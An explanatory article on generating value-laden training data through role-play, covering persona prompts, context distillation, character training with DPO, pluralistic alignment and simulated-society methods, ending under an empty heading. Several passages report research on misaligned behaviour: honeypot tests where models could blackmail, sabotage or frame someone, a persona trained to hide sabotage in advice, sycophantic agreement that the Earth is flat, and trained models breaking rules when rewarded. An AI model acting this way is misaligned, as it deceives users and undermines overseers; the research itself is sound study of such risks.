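# Role-play as a way to generate data for training language models on human values

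## What does it mean to generate training data on values by role-play?

A language model is a program that continues text. If the text suggests that the next writer is a frightened patient or a scrupulous lawyer, the model produces words that such a person might write. Developers and researchers use this ability to make training data by instructing a model to write as a character, collecting what it writes, and training a model on that text. When the characters face questions about what is right or what matters most, the aim is to shape the trained model's values. The instruction to write in character is called a role-play prompt, and the description of the character, which can be one phrase or a full life story, is called a persona. The model that writes the data is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student, though one model can be both.

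### Learning from examples, and what the examples cost

Training starts with pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used 400 billion tokens for this, mostly from web pages and books. A pretrained model can continue a sermon or a forum quarrel equally well, and has no fixed role of its own.

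Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on a much smaller set of texts, typically questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate. SFT examples show only what to do, while preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better, also show what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. An older method uses them to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

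Askell and colleagues compared imitation with learning from comparisons. Comparisons helped considerably when answers could be ranked on a scale, such as which of two situations was more pleasant, but hardly at all when the question was yes or no, such as whether an act was morally acceptable. Advice to someone in difficulty can usually be ranked from better to worse, which is a reason to collect pairs of responses for comparison.

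A value-laden example is a training example whose good answer depends on a judgement about what matters or what is right. Such examples are expensive to get from people. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that one human preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more, against less than a cent for a model's. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk with language models, often about their own values or about something controversial where they lived. Each person spent 70 minutes, so the 8,011 conversations cost about £2 each. Bigger problems than the cost were that the participants all used English, were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and disagreed with one another. They disagreed even on whether it mattered that a model should reflect their values, with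 answers that averaged 54 on a 100-point scale and spread widely in both directions. A single rater settles very little about a value-laden question, so a dataset needs many raters and has to record who they are.

People can also choose only among the replies they are shown, which a model has usually written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their preferred replies to everyday requests, and gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, the models' replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of the people's preferences. Someone who wanted a reply that drew on religious faith would often not find one. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, point out that as models come to write better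 than ordinary annotators, useful corrections require annotators who are rarer and more expensive.

Lambert reports in the textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that model-written data has largely replaced human-written data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The chapter adds that the leading companies still treat human judgements as a competitive advantage for preference data.

### People in character, then models

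People role-played to produce training data before language models did. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) wanted chatbots with a consistent personality. They had crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, invent 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. One persona describes a man who likes to ski, hates Mexican food and has a wife who no longer likes him. Other workers, paired at random, each played a persona and chatted to get to know their partner. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 dialogues. Early participants talked too much about themselves, so the researchers told workers to ask questions as well as answer them. Others copied phrases from their personas, so the software rejected those messages.

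OpenAI (2022) trained the first ChatGPT partly on conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, writing the messages for each with suggestions from a model. The trainers also ranked alternative replies to produce comparison data.

In an early example of models playing both parts, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo talk to each other. One played a user with a task and the other played an assistant with the relevant skill. For example, a stock trader and a Python programmer built a trading program together. A model also generated 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each combination, which gives 25,000 conversations. People wrote the initial prompts and did not intervene after that.

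The two copies did not stay in character reliably. Sometimes the assistant began giving orders and the user obeyed, although the prompt included the rule "Never flip roles!" Sometimes the assistant repeated the instruction back, or promised to act and did nothing. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over. Li and colleagues added rules that ended a conversation when the roles reversed or when it reached 40 messages. The data was still good enough to train on. They fine-tuned a small open model, LLaMA 7B, on the conversations, and GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the result above the original on 14 of 20 tasks of the same kind. The test was small, and the tasks were mostly practical. The main source of values in the data was one line of the prompt, an instruction for the assistant to decline on moral or legal grounds where necessary and to explain why.

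### Where the role sits

Training data on values can use roles in several places, and an invented case shows what each contributes. A nurse has twice seen a colleague, who is also a friend, sign out morphine that no patient received. Should the nurse report it?

The teacher model can play the user. Given a prompt to write as a nurse on a short-staffed ward who owes a friend a favour, it produces a message asking for advice. It would write a different message as a student nurse in the first month of training, or as a ward manager who has ignored an earlier complaint. Playing users in this way produces many situations for the training data, but not the answers to them.

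The assistant writes the answer, and it can also be given a role. Here the prompt describes an adviser who is frank and kind and will not treat a patient's pain as a detail. The adviser might reply that the missing morphine must be reported to someone with the authority to investigate, then explain how the nurse could speak to the friend first. The question and reply together make an SFT example. Adding a second reply, from a model given no role, makes a preference pair. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs this way for character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and apparent values.

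The teacher can also write as other people with a stake in the nurse's decision. As the colleague, it may describe an addiction and a fear of losing everything. As a patient, it may describe a night in pain that nobody could explain. The assistant can use these passages, which the nurse doesn't need to see, to write a second draft. That draft might mention treatment programmes for staff, or the patients who went without pain relief.

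Finally, a model can act as an LLM judge, deciding which of two replies is better. It may play an official applying a rule, such as to prefer the reply that better protects people who cannot protect themselves, or a person with opinions, such as a retired teacher in Osaka. *Constitutional AI* (2022) made the rule-applying judge well known. It replaced human labels for harmlessness with the judgments of a model that applied written principles, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

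Role-play can affect the student differently in each of these places. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to produce the assistant's words and only reads the user's. A poorly written user, such as the nurse, therefore narrows the range of situations the student sees in training, while a poorly written assistant, such as the adviser, directly affects how the student answers.

### Taking the instruction away

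The model that wrote the adviser's reply had a description of the adviser in its prompt. Developers want a student model that answers the same way without the description. Askell and colleagues introduced the technique for this, context distillation. They had a prompt that made a pretrained model behave like a decent assistant, but it took up room in the model's limited input and required extra computation every time.

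Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would have had a different effect from giving it the prompt as input. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning it on that list teaches it to expect texts that begin 1, 2, 3. Likewise, fine-tuning on the sample conversations would have taught the model to expect more texts like them, whereas the researchers wanted it to behave as though it had just read them.

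1. They wrote the context, fourteen fictional conversations of about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate.
2. They put this context in front of other text, half of it pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and ran their largest model over the whole.
3. For each token of that other text they stored the fifty likeliest predictions and their probabilities.
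4. They trained models on the same text without the context, so that the new predictions approached the stored ones.

The quantity that this training makes small is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the context, X the other text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position it adds up p₀(k) · log( p₀(k) / p_θ(k) ) over every possible next token k, and it reaches zero only when the two models agree. Since the researchers had stored only fifty predictions, they lumped all the others into a fifty-first category.

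Distillation worked fairly well. On toxicity tests, the larger distilled models were about as non-toxic as the prompted ones. Contractors who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. The character also carried over to situations that the script had left out. None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues still wanted a model that is honest about itself, and feared that prompting would produce an "honest-seeming facade" copied from training data.

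In that original version, the teacher only rated existing text. Today, the teacher more commonly writes answers under the instruction, and the student trains on those answers with the instruction deleted. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used this version in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). While Claude drafted its answers, they added guidance to the system prompt, the text before a conversation that sets a model's role and rules. They removed the guidance before training. A written answer carries less information than fifty probabilities per token, but it can train a student that divides text into tokens differently from the teacher. Teacher and student are often the same model, and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines the method that way, with the prompt as the only difference between them.

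A student trained on a teacher's finished answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a variant in which the student writes answers without the context, and training moves each of its predictions towards those of a teacher that has the context. Every version needs a new training run for each new context, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out, so a developer who rewrites the adviser's character has to train again.

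### Whose values

"Human values" has two meanings in this work. The first is the values that a developer writes down for its model. Askell and colleagues chose "helpful, honest and harmless". They granted that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm, and held whoever deploys a system responsible for the definition. Longer statements of the values and character a developer wants are called constitutions. Success here means that the model follows the document, even when it has an incentive not to. Kutasov and colleagues test this with honeypot scenarios, which are staged so that a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model does so, with zero being a perfect score.

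In the second meaning, human values are the values surveyed people hold, whatever a developer may think of them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term pluralistic alignment for trying to build models that can represent the variety of people's values. A model may do this by adopting one group's outlook on request, or by giving answers that vary as a population's answers do. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) start from a survey of 92 countries and keep only the questions about what people ought to do or value. They then generate preference pairs from respondents' answers. This is a form of grounding, which means tying a persona to data about real people.

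Their test of success has no right answer in it. They put 900 dilemmas to a model trained for one country, and an LLM judge places each reply on a scale from 1 to 7 for one of nine cultural dimensions, such as how far a society rewards performance. The error is the average distance between the model's score m and the country's published score c:

MAE = (|m₁ − c₁| + … + |m₉ − c₉|) / 9

Training on their data cut this error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. The published scores come from a study of middle managers, so they only roughly represent a whole country. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of values commonly held there, not which was better.

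The same advice to the nurse can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a constitution puts patient safety first, but most people in some country would expect the nurse to settle the matter privately with the friend. A model that always advises a formal report would then pass the developer's test but not match that country's profile. More data of either kind would not remove the conflict, because the two tests have different correct answers.

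## How does a model answer in character to produce training examples?

A developer who has chosen a model's character still needs thousands of examples of that character at work. *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic's short account of training Claude 3, describes one way to produce them. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I'm not afraid to express disagreement with views that I think are unethical". Claude then wrote messages that people might send on matters related to a trait, including questions about values and about Claude itself. With the traits in its prompt, it wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a reward model on these rankings. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, but researchers checked closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

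Anthropic kept the traits broad because Claude talks with people who disagree about values. It considered having Claude adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, but thought this would be insincere. Moderate views would still be one political and moral outlook, and claiming to have no views would mislead people, because training leaves a model with leanings anyway. Anthropic chose instead to train Claude to be open about its leanings and curious about other people's.

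Anthropic has since expanded its method. In January 2026 it released an updated constitution, which staff had called the "soul" doc, as Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). It now trains Claude on documents that fit the constitution and on sample answers to difficult questions, then uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic has never disclosed the full details, so outside researchers had no working version to study until Maiya and colleagues released *Open Character Training* with all its code and data.

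In *Opening the black box of character training* (2025), Nathan Lambert contrasts character training with collections such as PersonaHub, which use thousands of personas to make training data varied. Character training instead uses a lot of data to refine a single personality.

### From a list of traits to pairs of answers

Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas. Most describe a manner of speaking or thinking, such as sarcastic, poetic or impulsive, but three directly concern values. The *flourishing* assistant tells hard truths and puts humanity's flourishing above all else, the *loving* assistant is gentle and cares for all living beings, and the *misaligned* assistant hides sabotage in advice that looks helpful.

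Each constitution consists of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Statements that begin with "I am" suit a model that has to play the part. Anthropic's earlier constitutions were instead instructions for a judge choosing between two responses.

Next, the researchers collected questions. They took some from LIMA, a small public set of carefully chosen questions and answers, and wrote several more for every statement in each constitution. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, then produced a longer list using the handwritten questions as examples.

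The teacher, the open model GLM 4.5 Air, answers all of these in character. Its system prompt describes it as a new AI system with a deep desire to express the traits in the constitution, and instructs it never to reveal the traits or comment on them. Giving the assistant a name and describing it as new made the teacher take on the role more readily. GLM writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers also wrote the start of that reasoning, a statement that it will act on its character traits.

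The student answers the same questions without a role. In each preference pair, the teacher's answer counts as better than the student's. The training data leaves out the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, which makes this a form of context distillation. Maiya and colleagues ran the process separately for three students that their makers had already trained as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (8, 7 and 4 billion parameters). The data comes to about 6 million tokens for each student and persona.

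The teacher's answer in each pair counts as better because the teacher wrote it. Nobody compares the two answers, so this holds even if the student gave kinder or wiser advice.

### What the training rewards

The student then learns from the pairs by DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a question q with a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, training makes this loss small:

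L(θ) = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(a⁺|q) / π_ref(a⁺|q) ) − log( π_θ(a⁻|q) / π_ref(a⁻|q) ) ] )

Here π_θ(a|q) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the student can move from the reference. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to change more before the loss becomes small.

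In the example of the nurse who suspects a friend of stealing morphine, the preferred answer comes from a teacher model playing the frank and kind adviser. The rejected answer is the student model's short, generic suggestion to consult hospital policy. The numbers below are invented and represent the natural logarithm of each answer's probability.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
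| Before training | −120 | −60 |
| After some training | −110 | −65 |
| Change | +10 | −5 |

Before training, the student and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, the bracket contains 10 − (−5) = 15. Multiplying by β gives 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss has fallen to about 0.20. The pair also has less influence on further training, because its influence is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18.

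The student is still far more likely to write the generic answer than the adviser's, with log-probabilities of −65 and −110. The DPO loss depends only on how these values have changed relative to the reference. It would also be 0.20 if the adviser's answer had fallen from −120 to −125 and the generic one from −60 to −80, even though the student would then be less likely than before to write the adviser's answer. Maiya and colleagues added a second term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, that rises when the preferred answer becomes less likely, and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token to keep training stable.

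The loss doesn't depend on why the preferred answer is better. GLM is a stronger model than the student, and its answers have their own typical phrasing and length, so each pair contrasts two models as well as two characters. In *Does model size matter?* (2026), a blogger writing as Mo encountered this problem when training a reward model on the same kind of pairs for a sycophantic persona. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced short replies with repetitive openings, such as "A bold ...". Mo concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise a style of writing rather than a character.

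Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona cartography*, removed most of the difference by having the teacher write both answers. They trained models to be high or low in each of the five personality traits that psychologists commonly measure, including agreeableness and neuroticism. Pairs from a single teacher changed the intended trait with less effect on the other four.

### The model writes about itself

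After distillation, Maiya and colleagues train each student on texts that it writes about its own character. They call this stage introspection.

Most of the texts are self-reflections. The student receives the constitution again, with a note that it is in a reflective mood, and writes 1,000 responses to each of ten requests, for a total of 10,000 texts. The requests include a letter to an earlier version of itself, a diary entry that future versions will remember, a Wikipedia-style biography and an account of the legacy it would like to leave. In one response, a Llama model with the nonchalant persona said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles, beginning with an easy-going nature.

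The other 2,000 texts are ten-turn conversations between the student and a copy of itself, both in the same persona. Shorter conversations tended to be dull, and longer ones often became too esoteric to understand. In half the conversations, the prompt gives the copies complete freedom, and in the other half it invites them to reflect on themselves. The software swaps the user and assistant roles after every turn, so the model always writes as the assistant. Two sarcastic copies produced a very detailed analysis of watching paint dry, and two *flourishing* copies discussed where supportive conversation ends and clinical therapy begins.

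The researchers then train the student on all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens, by supervised fine-tuning, again without the constitution. For the conversations, they keep a short system prompt explaining that the other party is an identical AI, because otherwise the student might learn to treat ordinary users as copies of itself.

A constitution of ten sentences leaves most of a character undefined. The *flourishing* constitution has no rule about therapy, but a model that plays the character at length has to take some position on it. Maiya and colleagues regard each text as a sample from the many detailed characters that would fit the constitution, and training on thousands of texts as a way to settle the details. They also expected the method to work because earlier researchers had found that a model can pick up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text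 seems unrelated to those traits, and others had changed models' apparent beliefs with synthetic documents implying that AI assistants held those beliefs. The prose of the conversations also varied much more than that of the self-reflections, which made the trained models' writing less repetitive.

These explanations are partly speculation, as Maiya and colleagues acknowledge. The full method beat distillation alone in their tests, but it also used more than twice as much training data, and they did not compare it with the same amount of other in-character text. *A list of research directions in character training* (2026) describes the relative importance of self-reflection and self-interaction as an open question.

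### Which traits the trained models choose

Maiya and colleagues test whether training has changed a model's personality by measuring what they call revealed preferences. They don't rely on the model's descriptions of itself because these often don't match its behaviour. In a system prompt, they name two traits, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*, drawn at random from a list of about 150, and tell the model to adopt whichever it would most like to, without revealing its choice. The model then answers a message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and an LLM judge decides from the answer which trait the model chose.

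The researchers collected 25,000 such judgements, which is roughly 330 contests for every trait, and converted them into Elo scores, the rating system from chess. If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of contests that A wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 200-point lead therefore means winning about 76% of the time. They repeated the test with two other wordings, one asking for the trait that felt most like the model and one asking for a random choice.

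Before character training, Qwen favoured methodical and formal answers, Llama more colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable, enthusiastic and even anxious ones. Training these student models on the *loving* constitution spread out their trait ratings, indicating stronger preferences for and against traits, and made their rankings more alike. The average Spearman correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a list of 150 traits, this means that two models' positions for the same trait typically differed by about 46 places before training and 22 after.

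The *flourishing* and *loving* constitutions both made arrogance and similar traits less common. *Flourishing* also made the models more ethical and less sycophantic, while *loving* made them gentler and more contemplative. The *misaligned* constitution made them more argumentative and less remorseful. Maiya and colleagues stress that the constitutions describe only the desired behaviour, so the decline of opposite traits suggests that the models learned a whole character rather than a list of phrases.

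These results also have less favourable explanations. A model trained on millions of tokens of gentle text may sound gentle even when it has picked the trait *arrogant*, and the judge would then record a preference for gentleness. All three students also learned from GLM, so they may have converged partly towards its manner. However, Baines and colleagues found that students behaved essentially the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GLM as the teacher. GLM was also the judge in the preference test, and Maiya and colleagues accept that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity. They recommend human raters and a variety of judges.

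### Coherence and general ability

The same judge compared the coherence of answers to 500 questions. One alternative to character training was to put the constitution in the system prompt, and another was activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it generates text. The researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. The table gives the share of comparisons that the fully trained models won, averaged over all personas, with standard errors between 2 and 7 percentage points.

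| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Distillation without introspection | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

For Gemma, the advantage over a prompt is about one standard error, which is too small to mean much. The researchers had the impression that Gemma already followed a constitution in its prompt with less exaggeration than the other two models. Steering often went wrong in an obvious way. When asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama wrote a rant in capital letters with dozens of words joined by hyphens. The character-trained Llama congratulated the user on a few minutes of scrolling through YouTube comments.

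Maiya and colleagues also ran five standard multiple-choice tests on the three personas most closely related to values. The *misaligned* persona lowered scores the most. In Llama, it reduced the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, and on the science questions of ARC Challenge from 59.2% to 41.9%. Llama may have been answering in character rather than losing ability, because the persona's constitution favours plausible but misleading information, and many of the teacher's answers in the training data were therefore subtly wrong. Qwen with the same persona lost less than one point on MMLU, so the effect varies a good deal between models.

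The researchers found no other notable losses, but their figures show one on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Although Qwen was trained to tell hard truths, its score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the *flourishing* persona and 47.4% with the *loving* one. The standard errors are just over one point, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Average ability held up well, and Qwen gained more than ten points with both personas on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

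### Side effects on other traits

Other researchers have tested the released models with different judges. *EigenBench* (2025) has a group of models judge one another's answers against a constitution, without knowing which model wrote each one. Its results for Llama suggest that the *loving* training worked.

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) extended the comparison to Qwen models with all 11 personas and scored each of them on every constitution. The judges included Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge's verdicts count for more when the group rates that judge's own answers highly, and a model's score is

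1500 + 400 · log₁₀(N · t)

where N is the number of models and t is the model's share of the group's trust. On the constitution it had learned from, the average model gained 156 points over the original Qwen, which means about two and a half times the original's share of trust. Sycophancy gained most, at 241 points. Goodness, another name for the *flourishing* persona, gained only 15, probably because Qwen's makers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest.

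Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the *loving* one, reduced Qwen's goodness score. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the *misaligned* constitution, more than the model trained to be misaligned, which gained 115. Prompting the model to be sarcastic did not have this effect, because the judges treated the sarcasm as an obvious performance. The misalignment scores are the least certain, because the method assumes that models that fit a constitution are also good judges of it, and a model that sabotages its work may not be. Developers who want a witty assistant would still benefit from testing its other traits.

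Some of the change may come from the procedure itself. Baines and colleagues trained a control model on a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five personality traits. They measured how often it apologised to users who had wrongly corrected it. The control training changed this rate almost as much as training for high agreeableness did. In Lambert's experience, a personality is easy to imprint on a model, but data meant to produce one can go wrong in unexpected ways.

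### Larger models and other settings

All three of Maiya and colleagues' student models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Mo repeated the process with the sycophantic persona on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training rearranged the larger model's preferences less. The correlation between its trait rankings before and after training was 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the smaller model. After training, the smaller model agreed with users that the Earth is flat, while the larger one praised their curiosity but told them the Earth is round. This evidence is weak because it comes from one persona, 2,000 comparisons and a small judge model.

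Model size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Baines and colleagues made the method work on models of up to 32 billion parameters. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Gemma and two Qwen models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to be cautious with money and other resources. They hope that a misaligned but cautious AI would accept a modest deal with people rather than take a risk to seize more. The character they specified takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

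They replaced DPO with a method in which the student writes its own answers and is trained to bring its predictions closer to those of a copy with the constitution in its prompt. All four models followed the constitution well when it was in their prompts. After training without it there, both Gemma models almost matched their prompted teachers, while the Qwen models improved much less. Lambert had also found Qwen's existing personality harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's.

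Dhoot and colleagues also compared 12 versions of the constitution. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures that begin with "Whenever". Adding worked examples, half favouring the safe option and half the gamble, usually made the results worse. The models' general knowledge hardly changed, but all four became more inclined towards immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

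Models that reason at length before answering need a different method, since DPO works less well on them, according to *A list of research directions in character training*. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with synthetic documents, context distillation and reinforcement learning. Their constitutions included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, because these are easy to measure. The original model rarely chose the listed cheese or the American company, but the trained models almost always did. Training on two of the three constitutions also made the model somewhat more likely to take harmful actions in a simulated workplace. The models learned to break the rules when later training rewarded it.

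The released models also lose much of their character outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise* used a classifier that Maiya and colleagues had built to recognise personas, mainly to test whether models stay in character under pressure. In chat, the classifier identified the personas with scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the same models worked as agents, using software tools to complete a task and then sending an email, their emails scored 0.29 to 0.55. These scores were still well above the 0.09 expected from guessing, and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models trained only with distillation, so introspection helped here too. One reader pointed out that the models may write more neutrally in emails, as people do, and suggested testing emails written in an ordinary chat.

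## How are simulated encounters between people turned into training data?

Character training rewards an answer for fitting the intended character, regardless of what would happen to someone who acted on it. Simulated encounters add those consequences to the data. A model drafts an answer, plays the people who would be affected by it or have an opinion about it, and rewrites the answer based on their reactions.

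This approach draws on accounts of how people acquire norms. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, argue that people learn social values by acting, hearing what others think and adjusting, while language models train in isolation and learn to recite safe phrases. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, draw on the sociological view that values form when people weigh everyone's concerns and the consequences of an action. The two groups founded the approach with their systems, Stable Alignment and MATRIX. Both systems date from the time of GPT-4, so their scores are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of what models can do now.

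### A hundred agents comment on a draft

Liu and colleagues built three simulated societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, using the OpenAI models text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. Each agent is a language model with a memory of its own earlier answers but no life story. The agents discussed 9,662 controversial or risky questions from a public Anthropic dataset, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.

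In each round, one agent receives a question and searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds a close match, the old answer goes into its prompt to keep its opinions consistent. The agent drafts a reply and sends it to a random selection of nearby agents. Each returns a rating and an explanation. The first agent then revises its draft and stores the new version in its memory.

GPT-3.5 Turbo plays separate observers without memory, who rate the draft and the revision from 1 to 7 for alignment with social values and for engagement. The simulation stops when the product of the two ratings no longer improves. Multiplying the ratings makes it hard for a society to score well by refusing everything.

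Larger models generally got better ratings, but increasing GPT-3 from 6.8 billion to 175 billion parameters made little difference. Models that had been through alignment training, and so had already learned much of what the discussion was meant to teach, did better and needed fewer rounds.

### Three stages of training on the record

The researchers turned the drafts, ratings, comments and revisions into 169,000 training examples for three stages:

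1. **Imitation.** The student sees several answers to one question and learns to favour the highest-rated one.
2. **Self-criticism.** The student sees a question and an answer, and learns to write the feedback.
3. **Realignment.** The student sees a question with a bad answer attached, and learns to write both the feedback and a better answer.

The model trained on the simulated data was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues kept LLaMA out of the simulation because training a model on its own output can make it worse.

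The first and third stages use a loss that takes account of how much better one answer is than another:

J = J_best + λ · Σ max( J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0 )

J_i is the ordinary SFT loss on answer i, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. r_i is the answer's rating, M is a constant, and λ is the penalty's weight, set to 0.2. Each sum covers three lower-rated answers to the same question.

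Suppose that M is 0.5 and that the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 2.0. An answer with a rating of 6 and a loss of 2.5 adds nothing, because 2.0 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 0. An answer with a rating of 3 and the same loss of 2.5 gives 2.0 − 2.5 + 2.0 = 1.5, which adds 0.3 to the total. Training makes this answer less likely until its loss reaches 4.0. DPO, by contrast, uses only the fact that one answer is better than another.

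People rated the trained models' answers to 200 questions from 1 to 10. They did the same for a version of the test that imitates an attack by attaching a harmful answer to each question. The last column gives accuracy on Moral Stories, where the model has to prefer a moral action to an immoral one.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Harmful answer attached | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 40% |
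| Alpaca, SFT on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 47% |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 63% |
| Stage 1 only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 70% |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 6.56 | 6.59 | 72% |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 78% |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 84% |

Every trained model between the first row and the last used data from the simulated society. SFT on the good answers alone helped much less, so the ratings, comments and revisions are worth keeping. But the results don't show that the society was necessary, because the researchers didn't train a student on answers that GPT-4 wrote and revised by itself.

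The third stage raised the score under attack from 6.59 to 8.23, a larger gain than on ordinary questions. Its training examples have the same form as the attack, a question followed by a bad answer, so some of this gain may come from practice with the format. The improvement on ordinary questions is harder to explain that way. In a separate comparison, human raters judged the fully trained model at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on ordinary questions and 69% of the time under attack.

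### One model plays the whole scene

Stable Alignment depends on models much stronger than the student. Pang and colleagues wanted a model to improve without such help, so in MATRIX the model in training plays every character. They compare this to a monopolylogue, a show in which one performer plays all the roles. One character carries out an answer, and the others experience the results instead of only commenting on the answer.

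The researchers work through the request "How to steal money from a bank?"

1. The model gives a first answer. It has had no safety training, so it complies and describes robbery, card skimming, online fraud and terrorist attacks.
2. It invents a cast of up to four roles. One is the user who will follow the advice, here an aggressive robber in financial difficulty. The others are a bank employee and a police officer. A scene can also include objects, such as a bank or a calculator, each with a written state that the characters' actions can change.
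3. The robber carries out the answer step by step, first studying the bank's security and then trying to reach the vault. The employee tries to talk the robber out of it.
4. A moderator, played by the same model, checks each action against common sense and what has already happened, and rejects the impossible ones. It also decides which characters would notice the action, so that they can keep secrets from one another.
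5. After each possible action, the model writes a critique that considers whether the action could cause harm or conflict with society's values. The robber escapes with the money, the police investigate, and the critiques mention trauma, deaths and a loss of trust in banks.
6. The scene ends when nobody has anything left to do or after 12 actions. The moderator can also stop it early if the user's actions no longer make sense. It then condenses its notes into a paragraph on the consequences.
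7. The model receives the question, its first answer and this paragraph, and writes a new answer.

The critiques in this example are uneven. Two of the six contain the same sentence about trust in the banking system, and another treats the robber's arrest as a conflict with the value of upholding the law. None of the characters is a customer, although the theft would also hurt customers. A revision can still succeed because the model only needs to recognise that the first answer would lead to serious harm.

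Simulating a scene for every question is slow. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering took 342 seconds with the simulation and 3.5 seconds without it. Pang and colleagues therefore ran MATRIX on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 helpful requests, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the revised answers and on text from the simulations. The trained model answered in about 6 seconds.

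### How the trained model compared with others

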